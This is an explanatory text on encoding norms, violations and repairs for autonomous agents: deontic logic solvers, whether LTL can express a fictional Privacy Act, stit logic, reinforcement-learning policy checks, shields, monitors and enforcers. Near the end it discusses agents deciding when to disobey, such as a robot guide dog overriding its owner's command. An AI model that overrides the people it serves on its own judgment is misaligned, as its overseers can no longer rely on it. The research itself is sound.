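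Cabalar and Moar's solver already handles obligations, violations and the weakened axiom. It can also treat that axiom as a weak constraint, so it reports an unresolved conflict instead of returning no answer. Cabalar and Moar named a temporal version as the next step. *Deolingo*'s documentation lists an option for running programs through telingo but no built-in repeaters, so users have to write the propagation rules themselves. In *B*, Soldà and Eiter (2025) have since introduced a language for deontic planning.

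In *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, Schmitt (2025) approximated standard deontic logic in telingo by writing obligations as ordinary predicates. The agent had to cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into a hole. In one example, it must not share a tile with another moving figure, but if it does, it must move straight ahead. Agents learned fixed norms, but contrary-to-duty obligations and norms that changed over time remained difficult.

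A more recent experiment shows a problem that arises without achievement obligations. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) used the solver without time, checking each state separately, to supervise a simulated taxi. One rule requires the taxi to be at the destination whenever it has a passenger, and a second requires it to head there if it isn't. The taxi violates the first rule as soon as it picks somebody up, because it can't be at the destination yet. A similar pair of rules requires it to be somewhere safe during a hurricane and, failing that, to head towards safety.

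The supervisor allowed only the actions with the fewest violations. Over 100 episodes, this had the following effects:

| Average per episode | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| not heading towards the destination | 0.39 | 0.0 |
| not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| not heading towards safety | 6.97 | 0.0 |

The taxi delivered its passenger in 98% of episodes without the supervisor and 55% with it, partly because the supervised taxi sometimes waited in a safe place until time ran out. The secondary duties worked as intended, since the supervised taxi always headed the right way. The figures for the primary duties are harder to interpret because "be at the destination" is an achievement obligation, but the rules encode it as a punctual one that arises again in every state. Even a taxi that takes the shortest route therefore collects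 a violation at each step. With an achievement obligation and a deadline, the same journey would involve no violation if the taxi arrived on time.

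## Whether linear temporal logic can express these norms

DeoTEL puts duties into the states of a trace alongside the facts. Many engineers would rather write norms in plain LTL, which has no symbol for duties, because tools for it already exist. A model checker takes a description of a system and an LTL formula, and determines whether every possible run satisfies the formula. Industry uses this technique on large designs. If LTL could express norms, a hospital could check its robot's program against the rules before using the robot.

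Governatori doubts that linear temporal logic can express these norms, and uses the fictional Privacy Act to argue the point. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) make the same argument against tools that check business processes. Below, F again means "eventually".

### The Privacy Act

Section 1 of the Act bans collecting personal information without a court order. Section 2 provides a defence if the collector destroys the information before accessing it. Section 3 bans anyone from collecting medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

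Personal and medical information do not overlap under the Act's definitions. Suppose a company without a court order collects both, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses the company for collecting it, but the company still never had permission to do so. It therefore had no permission to collect medical information either, and has violated section 3.

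Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors. They all agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical data was illegal. Governatori calls the poll "pseudo empirical", because only a court ruling on norms with the same structure, or an official interpretation of them, could settle the matter. The poll is also evidence only of what the Act means, and Governatori's critics accept that reading but disagree with him about LTL.

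### Governatori's translation

The obvious translation of "forbidden" is "never happens", so the ban on collecting personal data becomes G¬personal. If permission is the absence of a contrary duty, then "permitted" becomes F, or "eventually happens".

Writing the ban as G¬personal causes two problems. A rule that applies when somebody violates the ban would have the condition G¬personal ∧ personal, which is always false because G covers the present state as well as later ones. A court order also produces a contradiction, since G¬personal has no exceptions and the order implies F personal.

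Governatori deals with the exception by making the ban conditional on there being no order. For the defence in section 2, he turns ⊗, the connective from his chains of reparation, into a temporal operator. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true of a trace if one of these conditions holds:

- φ is true in every state.
- φ is false in some state, and ψ is true in that state or a later one.

With "order" for a court order, the whole Act becomes four formulas:

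| Formula | Intended meaning | What it requires of a trace |
|---|---|---|
| N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed) | Without an order, collecting personal data is forbidden, and destruction compensates for it. | Without an order, either nobody ever collects personal data, or a destruction follows a collection. |
| N2: order → F personal | An order permits collecting personal data. | With an order, somebody eventually collects personal data. |
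| N3: G¬personal → G¬medical | If personal data is off limits, so is medical data. | If nobody ever collects personal data, nobody ever collects medical data. |
| N4: F personal → F medical | If collecting personal data is permitted, so is collecting medical data. | If somebody eventually collects personal data, somebody eventually collects medical data. |

The company's conduct gives this trace, with no court order in any state:

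- state 0: nothing happens
- state 1: personal, medical
- state 2: destroyed
- every later state: nothing happens

A trace complies if all four formulas are true in every state. They are:

- N1 is true in states 0 and 1 because the destruction in state 2 follows the collection in state 1. From state 2 on, nobody collects personal data.
- N2 is true throughout because there is no order.
- N3 is true in states 0 and 1 because its condition, G¬personal, is false. From state 2 on, nobody collects data of either kind, so both halves are true.
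- N4 is true in states 0 and 1 because the company collects both kinds of data. From state 2 on, its condition is false.

The formulas therefore accept conduct that the Act forbids. This happens because N3 represents the ban on collecting personal data as the statement that nobody collects any. That statement becomes false when the company breaks the ban, so once the company violates section 1, the formulas no longer hold it to section 3. If the company had collected only medical data, N3 would have been false and the formulas would have rejected the trace.

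They also reject conduct that the Act allows. A company that has a court order but never uses it fails N2. A company that illegally collects personal data, destroys it and leaves medical data alone fails N4, although Governatori classifies this as weakly compliant. N1 can require a company to destroy data that it collected lawfully. Suppose there is no order in state 0, a court issues one in state 1, and the company then collects the data. N1 is already in force in state 0 and applies to the later collection, so the company must destroy the data.

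### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, trace the problem to reading "permitted" as "eventually happens". A permission to collect data says nothing about whether anybody will. They do not translate the Act section by section, and instead write one formula for each kind of trace:

- Fully compliant: G(order ∨ (¬order ∧ ¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
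- Weakly compliant: F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
- Violating: F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)))

A trace is fully compliant if every state either has a court order or involves no collection. It is weakly compliant if somebody illegally collects personal data at least once, a destruction follows every such collection, and nobody illegally collects medical data. Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas.

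The company's trace is not fully compliant, because the company collects data without an order in state 1. The first two parts of the weak compliance formula are true, but the third is false because of the medical data. The medical data also make the last formula true, so the trace is violating, as the lawyers said.

The new formulas also correct the other errors. In this table, there is no court order unless the first column mentions one:

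| Conduct | The Act | N1 to N4 | The reply's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| collects nothing | compliant | accept | fully compliant |
| has an order throughout, collects nothing | compliant | reject (N2) | fully compliant |
| collects personal data, then destroys it | weakly compliant | reject (N4) | weakly compliant |
| collects personal data and keeps it | not compliant | reject (N1, N4) | violating |
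| collects only medical data | not compliant | reject (N3) | violating |
| collects both, then destroys the personal data | not compliant | accept | violating |

The two sides disagree less about compensation than the exchange suggests. If there is never a court order, requiring N1 in every state is equivalent to G(personal → F destroyed), which the reply's second formula also requires. Governatori's temporal ⊗ handles compensation correctly in this example. The formulas are also right to reject the case where the company keeps the data, and the errors in the table come from the treatment of permission.

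Governatori also conjectures that a version of the paradox arises outside LTL, in any logic that, like standard deontic logic, permits whatever happens in at least one acceptable world. A world in which a violation is compensated is still legally acceptable, so such a logic would permit the violation.

### Who works out which norms apply

Governatori concedes that the example refutes one formalisation and leaves open whether LTL could represent the Act in some other way. He anticipates the reply that one could collect all the traces that breach no norm and derive formulas from them, but he calls this useless for two reasons. People would first have to work out which norms apply when and which traces violate them. And if the formulas come from a system's own traces, checking the system against them will always succeed.

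The objection about circular checking does not affect Alechina and colleagues. They derived their formulas from the Act, and the formulas then rejected a trace that someone else had constructed. The objection about human reasoning is stronger. Section 3 of the Act makes medical data depend on a permission, but the word "permitted" has no counterpart in the three formulas. Alechina and colleagues worked out that, under this Act, permission to collect personal data amounts to a court order, and wrote "order" wherever permission mattered.

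Suppose Parliament amends section 1 so that a person's consent also permits collection. In a rule-based logic, this requires one new rule, and permission to collect medical data follows through section 3. In the reply's formulas, someone has to notice that the amendment affects medical data too, and replace "order" with "order ∨ consent" in all six places. That is easy with three sections, but real privacy laws are much longer. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) observes that earlier formalisations covered small portions of privacy laws and often relied on ad hoc interpretations.

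*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) suggests that the two sides have different ideas of what it means to represent a norm. Governatori wants to express norms as rules, whereas Alechina and colleagues are content to describe the behaviour that complies with them.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that LTL cannot represent obligations, at least in the demanding sense that a formula for "p is obligatory" must be true of exactly those traces that comply with the obligation. Suppose there were such a formula. Its negation would then have to represent "p is not obligatory" in the same sense. Take a trace that complies with the obligation, so that the formula is true of it. The trace also complies with "p is not obligatory", because that only gives permission and so cannot be violated.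 The negation is therefore also true of the trace, which is a contradiction.

This proof uses negation but nothing about time, so it would rule out such an operator in any classical logic that treats complying with a norm as making its formula true. It does not apply to standard deontic logic, where O p can be true in a world where p is false. The theorem therefore does not undermine the reply, which includes no claim to have a formula for "obligatory".

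A machine can do some of the reasoning that Governatori assigns to people. Neufeld and colleagues start with norms in defeasible deontic logic and produce an LTL formula as follows:

1. List every combination of the basic facts.
2. For each combination, ask a theorem prover which duties apply.
3. Mark the combination as bad if one of those duties is unfulfilled.
4. Write an LTL formula that says the agent never enters a bad state.

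In an example from Neufeld's dissertation, one ought to save electricity if a room is empty, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The lights can be on or off and the room empty or occupied. Of these four combinations, only an empty room with the lights on violates the norm, so the norm can be written in linear temporal logic as G¬(on ∧ empty).

The number of combinations doubles with each fact, though the program only has to run once. The method also has difficulty with actions, because its formulas describe only states. In a computer game that Neufeld and colleagues built, a merchant who already has wood must not cut more from a tree. They encoded cutting as being at a tree in one state and at wood in the next. But a merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring spot where wood is already lying goes through the same two states, so the formula forbids that walk too.

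This method reduces the manual work, but the deontic logic still determines which norms apply. LTL only receives the result.

### One act of destruction for many violations

The reply's formula for weak compliance allows one destruction of data to make up for several illegal collections, a weakness that the company's trace does not show. Suppose a company without a court order collects personal data from a different person in each of states 1, 2 and 3, and destroys one person's data in state 4. The formula requires only that each illegal collection be followed by some destruction. The destruction in state 4 follows all three collections, so the trace is weakly compliant although the company still has two people's data.

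Alechina and colleagues mention two refinements. One is to write the defence as ¬read U destroyed, so that nobody reads the data until somebody destroys it. This captures "before accessing it" in section 2, which "destroyed" alone leaves out. The other is a time limit, such as requiring destruction in the next state. Neither solves the problem completely. A single destruction can satisfy the "until" for all three collections. A limit of one state would require separate acts of destruction in states 2, 3 and 4, but if the company collects all the data in state 1, one destruction in state 2 is again enough. The formula would have to match each repair to a particular violation, and to do that it must distinguish one person's data from another's.

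A time limit also matters because the formulas classify complete traces, while a regulator usually wants to know whether a company is complying now. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) describes a way to assess a trace that is still in progress. A norm is satisfied if every possible continuation satisfies it and violated if none does. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

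Applied to the requirement that a trace be at least weakly compliant, this gives the verdict "violated" as soon as the company collects medical data without an order. If the company only collects personal data and keeps it, the verdict stays inconclusive indefinitely, because the company could still destroy the data later. If the data had to be destroyed within one state, the verdict would be "violated" as soon as the next state passed without the data being destroyed.

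### How one duty absorbs the other

An engineer who wants an agent to follow two rules would naturally join their formulas with "and". For the hospital robot, the duty to stay and the duty to alert staff become:

- G¬unattended
- G(unattended → alert)

Neufeld and colleagues show that the alert rule then has no effect. If a trace satisfies the first formula, G¬unattended, the cart is never unattended. The condition of the second formula is therefore false in every state, so the trace satisfies the second formula too. This makes the joint formula equivalent to G¬unattended alone.

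The same proof works for any primary duty of this kind paired with a secondary duty that applies only when an agent violates the primary one. The reply's own formulas contain an example, since the formula for full compliance has no term for destruction.

Once the robot has left its cart, the joint formula is false whatever it does next. A learning method that maximises the probability of satisfying this formula therefore gives the robot no reason to alert anyone, just when the alert rule should guide it. An agent can also end up in this position without doing anything wrong. Robohub gives the example of a driving rule that requires 10 metres between vehicles, and a second rule that requires drivers to slow down if the car behind is closer than that. A tailgater can make the joint formula false for the driver in front.

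Accepting weak compliance leads to the opposite problem. We then require that the robot either be with its cart or alert staff in every state, which is equivalent to G(unattended → alert). This removes the primary duty, so the robot may leave whenever it likes as long as it sends alerts. Neufeld and colleagues prove this too, assuming that the secondary duty has no fallback of its own and that no other norm depends on the primary duty. They consider the result acceptable for the Privacy Act, where destruction legally compensates for the collection, but not for gentle murder, where it would permit any number of gentle murders.

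They illustrate both problems with the merchant, who must carry wood and ore through a forest to a market. Bandits attack in certain areas, and the merchant can fight, try to escape or hand over the goods. A "pacifist" merchant ought to avoid dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it ought to negotiate, which means handing over the goods. The merchant cannot reach the market without crossing at least one dangerous area.

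| Method | What the merchant does |
|---|---|
| LTL formula for full compliance | never leaves its home area |
| LTL formula for weak compliance | takes the most profitable route, through both dangerous areas |
| supervisor using defeasible deontic logic | behaves as the two rules intend |

The researchers picked the best permitted routes for the two LTL formulas by hand because the tool for enforcing such formulas during learning was still in development. The table therefore shows what the formulas permit, but not how well an agent would learn them.

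Both problems arise from putting the two duties into a single formula that is either true or false. Alechina and colleagues avoid them by keeping three formulas. An agent could aim for full compliance and settle for weak compliance if full compliance is no longer possible, and so retain both duties. The robot's four outcomes would require four formulas, ranked by preference.

Even so, a trace with one compensated violation falls into the same class as a trace with a hundred. Engineers could add formulas for "at least two violations", "at least three" and so on, but only up to some finite number. The later paper *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalises the agent for violations instead, so each further violation can make the total worse.

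## Whose duty the repair is

The formula G(unattended → alert) is true if there is an alert whenever the cart is unattended, no matter who raises it. If a passing visitor alerts the staff, the formula is true even though the robot did nothing. This may be enough to save the tablets, but a hospital that wants to know whether its robot follows the rules must be able to specify that the robot itself raised the alert.

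### Choices and what they guarantee

The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced a logic for this in 1988. Stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", treats time as a tree with a single past and a branching future. A complete path through the tree is a history. At each moment an agent has several choices, and each choice is the set of histories that are still possible once the agent has made it. The agent sees to it that p if p holds in every history in its choice. A robot that keeps quiet doesn't see to it that staff are alerted, even if a visitor happens to alert them, because the visitor might have walked past instead.

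John Horty added obligations to this logic in 2001, and Shea-Blymyer examines his version as a logic for autonomous systems. Each history has a value, and two definitions do the rest:

- One choice dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, every history it leaves open is at least as good as every history the other leaves open, and the same is not true in reverse.
- An agent ought to see to it that p if every undominated choice guarantees p.

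Suppose the robot first decides whether to stay with its cart. If it stays, it later decides whether to lock the cart for the night. If it leaves, it decides whether to alert staff.

| History | Value |
|---|---|
| stays, locks the cart | 4 |
| stays, does not lock the cart | 3 |
| leaves, alerts staff | 2 |
| leaves, keeps quiet | 1 |

Staying dominates leaving because the worst history after staying is better than the best history after leaving, so the robot ought to stay. If it leaves anyway, only the last two histories are still possible. Alerting staff now dominates keeping quiet, so the robot ought to alert staff. This secondary duty follows from the values, so nobody has to write a separate rule for it.

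The logic can also derive a secondary duty before anyone has violated the primary one. Shea-Blymyer's example is the holiday cottage, where having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. To find out what the owner ought to do if there is a fence:

1. Keep only the choices that leave open at least one history with a fence.
2. Compare these choices only on their histories with a fence.
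3. Check what every undominated choice guarantees. Here the white fence wins by 8 to 7, so any fence ought to be white.

The duty to have no fence still holds because the owner can still choose to have none. It disappears once a fence is unavoidable, which is the drowning problem again. Every remaining choice then guarantees a fence, so by the definition the owner ought to see to it that there is one. Shea-Blymyer points out that adding the original ban now produces a contradiction, although people easily understand that an unavoidable fence should at least be white.

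Dominance is also a demanding test. Suppose an unlocked cart is a disaster, so that staying and failing to lock it is worth 0. Merely because the robot might later fail to lock the cart, staying no longer dominates leaving, and the robot has no duty to stay. Other agents can also prevent dominance. If leaving is better when no visitor passes the cart and worse when one does, neither choice dominates, and the robot has no duty either way.

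### Checking and changing a learned policy

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid both problems by comparing expected values. They replace the unknown behaviour of others with probabilities and assume that the agent will make the best available choices later. They define an agent's obligations as whatever its best policy guarantees over its whole course.

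Duties therefore depend on the odds. If staying is worth 9, and leaving is worth 10 if no visitor comes and 1 if one does, the robot ought to leave whenever the chance of a visitor is below one in nine. A hospital that wants the robot to stay whatever the odds has to choose values that ensure this.

Their main example is a drone that carries hazardous biological material across a windy city to a hospital. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else. To check whether the drone has a given duty, a program does three things:

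1. It computes the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. It deletes every action that this policy doesn't use.
3. It runs Storm, a model checker for systems with probabilities, to determine whether what remains satisfies the formula.

The method works on fairly large models. Checking an obligation took 20 to 25 seconds on a model of a simulated cart balancing a pole, which had 50,000 states and over three million transitions.

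This drone's primary duty came from a high reward on the checkpoint. The researchers also forced it north, away from the checkpoint, to confirm that it then had a duty to return to the start. More generally, they propose finding every state that would indicate a violation and checking the secondary duty in each one.

The test shows that the best policy responds sensibly after things go wrong, but it is less clear that a duty has been violated every time. The primary duty concerns probabilities, so a drone that heads for the checkpoint has fulfilled it even if the wind then blows it north. The formula for the secondary duty depends only on whether the drone has gone north, so it applies equally after bad luck and after a bad choice. Going back to the start makes sense in both cases, but an apology or a fine would make sense only after a bad choice.

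If the best policy violates a duty, one can change the policy. The drone ought to avoid a children's playground with probability at least 0.75, but the most rewarding route ignores this, and the safe route is almost twice as long. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compute how small changes to the policy would affect the chance of avoiding the playground and the expected reward. They then tried two ways of using this information:

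| Method | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| original policy | close to 0 | 142 |
| improve both at once, with equal weight | close to 1 | just under 110 |
| improve safety when the chance is below 0.75, and reward otherwise | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

The alternating method earns more because it does not give up earnings to be safer than the duty requires. But the chance oscillates around the threshold, so the policy can fall slightly short of the duty.

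Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, require the policy to meet the threshold throughout. They start with a policy that satisfies the duty and go through the states one by one, switching to another action only if it increases the reward and keeps the probability high enough. They prove that the process ends with a policy that no single permitted switch can improve, although a better one may exist. In a six-state grid where a robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, this version stopped at an inferior policy. Adding random switches helped, but even the best setting found the optimal policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

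This method needs a policy that satisfies the duty. Once a violation has made the duty impossible to fulfil, no such policy exists, so somebody has to supply the secondary duty as a new constraint.

A policy that responds to violations also needs a record of them. In another test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allowed the drone to cross the playground if it visited the checkpoint, where staff inspect its cargo. This should have shortened the trip, but the expected reward fell below 40. The policy chose each move from the drone's location alone, so the drone couldn't take one route before the inspection and another after it. The hospital robot would have the same problem with its end-of-shift report unless its state recorded that it had left the cart and raised no alert.

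### Why two values are not enough

The values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the robot's table are more detailed than necessary if the language has no operators for time. The logician Yuko Murakami showed in 2005 that the same formulas are then valid whether histories can take any number as their value or only 0 and 1. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, proves that this no longer holds when the language can express that one duty comes after another.

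The robot example shows why. With only two values, staying dominates leaving exactly when every history after staying is worth 1 or every history after leaving is worth 0. Either way, all the histories on one side of the tree are equally good. No later choice on that side is better than any other, so the robot can't have a duty there that it could violate.

| History | Keeps the alert duty | Keeps the locking duty |
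|---|---|---|
| stays, locks the cart | 1 | 1 |
| stays, does not lock the cart | 1 | 0 |
| leaves, alerts staff | 1 | 0 |
| leaves, keeps quiet | 0 | 0 |

The values in the middle column give the robot a duty to alert staff after leaving, but none to lock the cart after staying. The values in the right column do the reverse. No assignment of zeros and ones gives the robot both duties.

van Berkel's own example has two people, John and Paul, who ought to try to work out their differences. If they succeed, they ought to thank each other, and if not, they ought to get help from friends. Every assignment of two values leaves at least one possible outcome of their first decision without any duty that they could violate.

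Van Berkel notes that assigning new zeros and ones at every moment makes the example consistent. But the values would then no longer show that leaving and alerting staff is worse than staying, since nothing would connect the values before and after the violation. Horty preferred a single value for each complete history, and the proof supports using more than two grades if that approach is followed. Van Berkel leaves open how conditional duties would behave in the temporal logic.

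### Preventing violations or responding to them

In all these examples, the violator has to carry out the repair. In institutions, someone else often has to act. Lawniczak and Benzmüller found this in the AI Act, where a breach by one body can create a duty for another. Computer scientists study such arrangements as normative multi-agent systems, in which several people or programs act under shared norms and an institution tracks violations.

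The institution may be able to prevent violations. A hospital could lock the robot's wheels until a nurse takes charge of the cart, and would then need no rule about alerts. Designers call this regimentation. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) argue that regimentation suits limited, predictable environments but not open ones, where situations arise that no designer foresaw. If a fire breaks out, a robot with locked wheels may block the corridor. They also point out that an unbreakable rule is more like a rule of a game than a legal or moral norm, since the only alternative to following it is not to take part.

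Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that institutions moving online may be tempted to replace norms with barriers, because blocking an action is easier on a digital platform than in the street. This can infringe people's rights. It also removes a source of information, since frequent violations may indicate a bad norm.

Preventing a learning agent from violating a duty can also keep it from learning to fulfill the duty itself. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents on random grids that contained coins, with a duty to avoid the coins with probability above 0.75. During training, a program called a shield blocked every action that would have violated the duty. Agents that otherwise learned only from rewards never learned to avoid the coins themselves, and without the shield their average chance of fulfilling the duty was below 0.2.

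The alternative is to leave the forbidden act possible and respond when somebody does it. This involves at least two more roles. A monitor detects and records the violation, and an enforcer imposes a sanction, such as a fine or, for a program that is still learning, a penalty in training. Both have duties of their own, which they can also violate.

This could require an endless series of rules. If the ward manager must report the robot, somebody must report a manager who keeps quiet, and somebody else must report that person's silence. Mellema and Dignum avoid the series by letting a norm apply to violations of itself. In their plaza example, the duty to call out litterers can become a duty to call out anyone who litters or who fails to call somebody out, so a single rule covers every level.

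The rule still needs a witness who is willing to follow it. If everyone on the plaza who notices the problem stays silent, they all violate the rule. The logic can represent this outcome, which is useful in a social simulation, but a hospital would also want a monitor that doesn't depend on bystanders' goodwill.

### Matching repairs to violations

An enforcer also has to know which violations are still unrepaired. In the fictional Privacy Act, the formula for weak compliance allowed a company to make up for three illegal collections of data by destroying data once. Mellema and Dignum prevent this by recording when each violation happened and counting the repairs since then. A violation counts as repaired once there have been at least as many repairs as there were unrepaired violations at that time, including the new one.

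Suppose the robot leaves its cart twice and raises one alert:

- state 1: it leaves the cart
- state 2: it is back with the cart
- state 3: it leaves the cart again
- state 4: it alerts staff

| Violation | Open violations at that time | Alerts from then until state 4 | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| state 3 | 2 | 1 | no |

If the robot raises another alert in state 5, that makes two since state 3, and the second violation is repaired too. Repairs therefore always go to the oldest open violation.

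That makes sense for debts, where a payment usually reduces the total no matter which bill it was for. It is odd for the cart, because the alert in state 4 brings someone to a cart that is unattended now, but under this logic it counts as the repair for an absence that ended two states earlier.

The Privacy Act shows the same limitation. If a company collects data from Ann, Ben and Carla and then destroys Carla's, counting correctly leaves two violations open, but it marks Ann's case as repaired although the company still has her data. If the company instead destroys all three sets at once, counting wrongly leaves two violations open, because the definition counts the states in which a repair happens and not what the repair achieves.

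A system can handle these cases correctly only if it labels each violation with what it concerns as well as when it happened. Mellema and Dignum describe earlier monitoring systems that create a separate instance of a norm for each case, so they can link a violation to its own sanction. One of these systems can also plan, and it accepts a plan that violates a norm only if the plan also repairs the violation. Its drawback is that a violated instance can't become active again, so the system has to create a new one if the duty continues.

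Mellema and Dignum's definition of obligation also has a gap, which they illustrate with rent. Under it, a tenant has no obligation to pay for June until they have paid for May or the deadline for May has passed. An agent that consults only its current obligations would therefore not start saving for June until then.

### When the other party decides

A violation usually wrongs somebody, and that person may have a say in what happens next. A landlord can charge a late fee, let the matter go or agree to a later date. Dong, van der Torre and Yu, in *Contrary-to-Duty Rights* (2025), argue that logics of obligation overlook this because they start with the violator's duties. They start instead with the rights of the other party, using distinctions that the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld drew in 1913. For a lease, these give four kinds of right after a breach:

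- Claim: as soon as the rent is late, the tenant owes the landlord a late fee.
- Power: the landlord may declare a violation, and the tenant owes the fee only if the landlord does so.
- Privilege: if the landlord fails to provide heating, the tenant may withhold rent.
- Immunity: if there is a recognised exception, such as an event outside the tenant's control, the landlord cannot declare a violation.

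There is also a power to revise the duty, for example by moving the rent's due date from the first of the month to the tenth. The tenant is then immune from any declaration that the original date was missed.

The paper's main example is a contractor who renovates a park for a city that then pays late. In simplified notation, where angle brackets contain an act and the formula after them describes its result, the contractor's possible rights against the city are:

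- Claim(compensation | unpaid)
- ⟨contractor declares a violation⟩ Claim(compensation | unpaid)
- ⟨both revise the contract⟩ Claim(payment within 30 days | exception)

Which of these are available depends on the contract:

| What follows the late payment | Who has to act | Does the city owe compensation? | What happens to the duty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| automatic claim | nobody | yes, unless there is an exception | it ends or continues, as the contract specifies |
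| declared violation | the contractor | yes | it ends or continues, as the contract specifies |
| waiting | nobody | no | it stays as it is |
| revision | both parties | no | a new duty replaces it |

For any given payment, the contractor can declare a violation or the parties can revise the contract, but not both. If they try to do both at nearly the same time, the earlier act stands.

The violation markers in other logics lack this. With the library's marker V, the duty to pay follows automatically. If the contractor has a power instead, a program has to record both that the city missed the payment and that the contractor has treated this as a violation. Only the second record creates a duty to compensate. Whether that is desirable depends on whom the duty protects. A contractor can reasonably overlook a late payment, but the duty to raise an alert about an unattended medicine cart has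 to arise automatically because it protects patients who may not know that anything is wrong.

Dong and colleagues also describe how a program acting for the contractor might choose. The program compares options in pairs. It gives each reason a justifying weight, which measures how far the reason makes an option acceptable, and a requiring weight, which measures how far it rules out the alternative. An option is permissible against the alternative if its justifying weight is at least equal to the alternative's requiring weight. It is required if its requiring weight also exceeds the alternative's justifying weight.

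In the example, a 30-day extension has a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 4, while declaring a violation has 3 of each, so the program must choose the extension over declaring a violation. Between a 14-day and a 30-day extension, either is permissible, and fairness to the contractor is the reason to choose 14 days.

The numbers are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the result. The example also never compares the 14-day extension with declaring a violation or waiting, although the rules require an option to pass the test against every alternative. More fundamentally, the paper specifies a language and some constraints but leaves the formal semantics to future work, so nobody can yet prove what follows from a contract written in it. The model also sets no time limit on waiting, so a city could remain uncertain indefinitely about whether it will owe compensation.

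### Violations that question the norm

Sometimes the fault lies with the norm, and repairing the violation leaves the real problem in place. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore want institutions to find out why an agent broke a norm before they respond. They distinguish four kinds of intentional violation, which they call disobedience, from unintentional ones:

| Kind | Example | Response | What may need to change |
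|---|---|---|---|
| direct disobedience | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | sanction | monitoring |
| justified violation | the taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | record the violation and waive the sanction | nothing |
| civil disobedience | activists post images about breast self-examination that a platform bans as explicit | sanction, and a record for those who review the norms | the norm |
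| trolling | a car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that fines don't matter to them | sanction, with no say in the review | the sanction |
| unintentional violation | an agent did not know about the norm | usually a milder response | how the institution explains its norms |

Slavkovik and colleagues call the medical emergency a norm exception, but in their system the taxi still violates the speed limit. The cottage by the cliff is different because the ban on fences doesn't apply there, so there is no violation to excuse. Their system separates the norms from the policy for enforcing them, so a violation stays on record even when the sanction is waived. An institution can then see how often it waives a sanction and may decide to write a real exception into the norm.

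Their procedure for sorting cases runs as follows:

1. Determine which norms applied and whether the agent violated any of them.
2. If the agent has a valid justification and the enforcement policy accepts it, waive or reduce the sanction.
3. Otherwise, if the agent has a valid excuse, treat the violation as unintentional.
4. Otherwise, treat it as civil disobedience if the agent acted openly, explained the protest and accepts the sanction.
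5. Otherwise, treat it as trolling if the agent acted openly, gives no reason and appears to want the sanction.
6. Treat everything else as direct disobedience.

The fourth step is strict, because an activist who posts the images openly, explains why the rule is harmful and then appeals against the ban does not accept the sanction. If the platform rejects the appeal, the case goes into the same category as a taxi speeding to save time, and the people who review the norms never see it. Yet the appeal does not weaken the activist's argument about the rule. Whistleblowers, who may need to stay anonymous, would have a similar problem, and Slavkovik and colleagues leave them out of the scheme.

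Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure also assumes the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave a process for contesting decisions to future work. The procedure could borrow from Mellema and Dignum's rules for negligent bystanders, so that an institution that ignores a valid justification would itself be in violation and owe the agent a repair. Nobody has tested the procedure on a running system. Slavkovik and colleagues decided against building a toy version because they expected to learn little from it.

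An agent under such a regime also needs a way to decide when to disobey. Slavkovik and colleagues use the same two weights as Dong and colleagues, and in their example open protest ranks above both obeying the rule and posting the images quietly. Bench-Capon and Modgil would have the agent reason about the values a norm serves, such as safety or health, and break the norm when compliance would defeat them. For example, a robot guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car running a red light disobeys its owner's command but protects the owner, which is presumably the purpose of the obedience rule.

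Weak compliance does not capture these differences. If serving a ban or paying a fine counts as compensation, the activist, the hurried taxi and the car owner who enjoys being fined are all weakly compliant once they have done so. A platform that records only whether users have served their bans would lose the evidence that one of its rules needs changing.

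## Training agents with penalties for each violation

Institutions can fine learning programs as well as people, and most work on this uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action in its current state, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state, often partly by chance. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps from now is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. During training the agent estimates how much discounted reward each action will lead to in each state, and its policy is to choose the action with the highest estimate.

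A designer adds a norm by subtracting from the reward whenever the agent breaks it. The designer has to decide what counts as a violation and how large the penalty should be. Secondary duties make both decisions harder, because an agent that has already broken the primary duty must still lose more reward if it also breaks the secondary one.

### A theorem prover at every step

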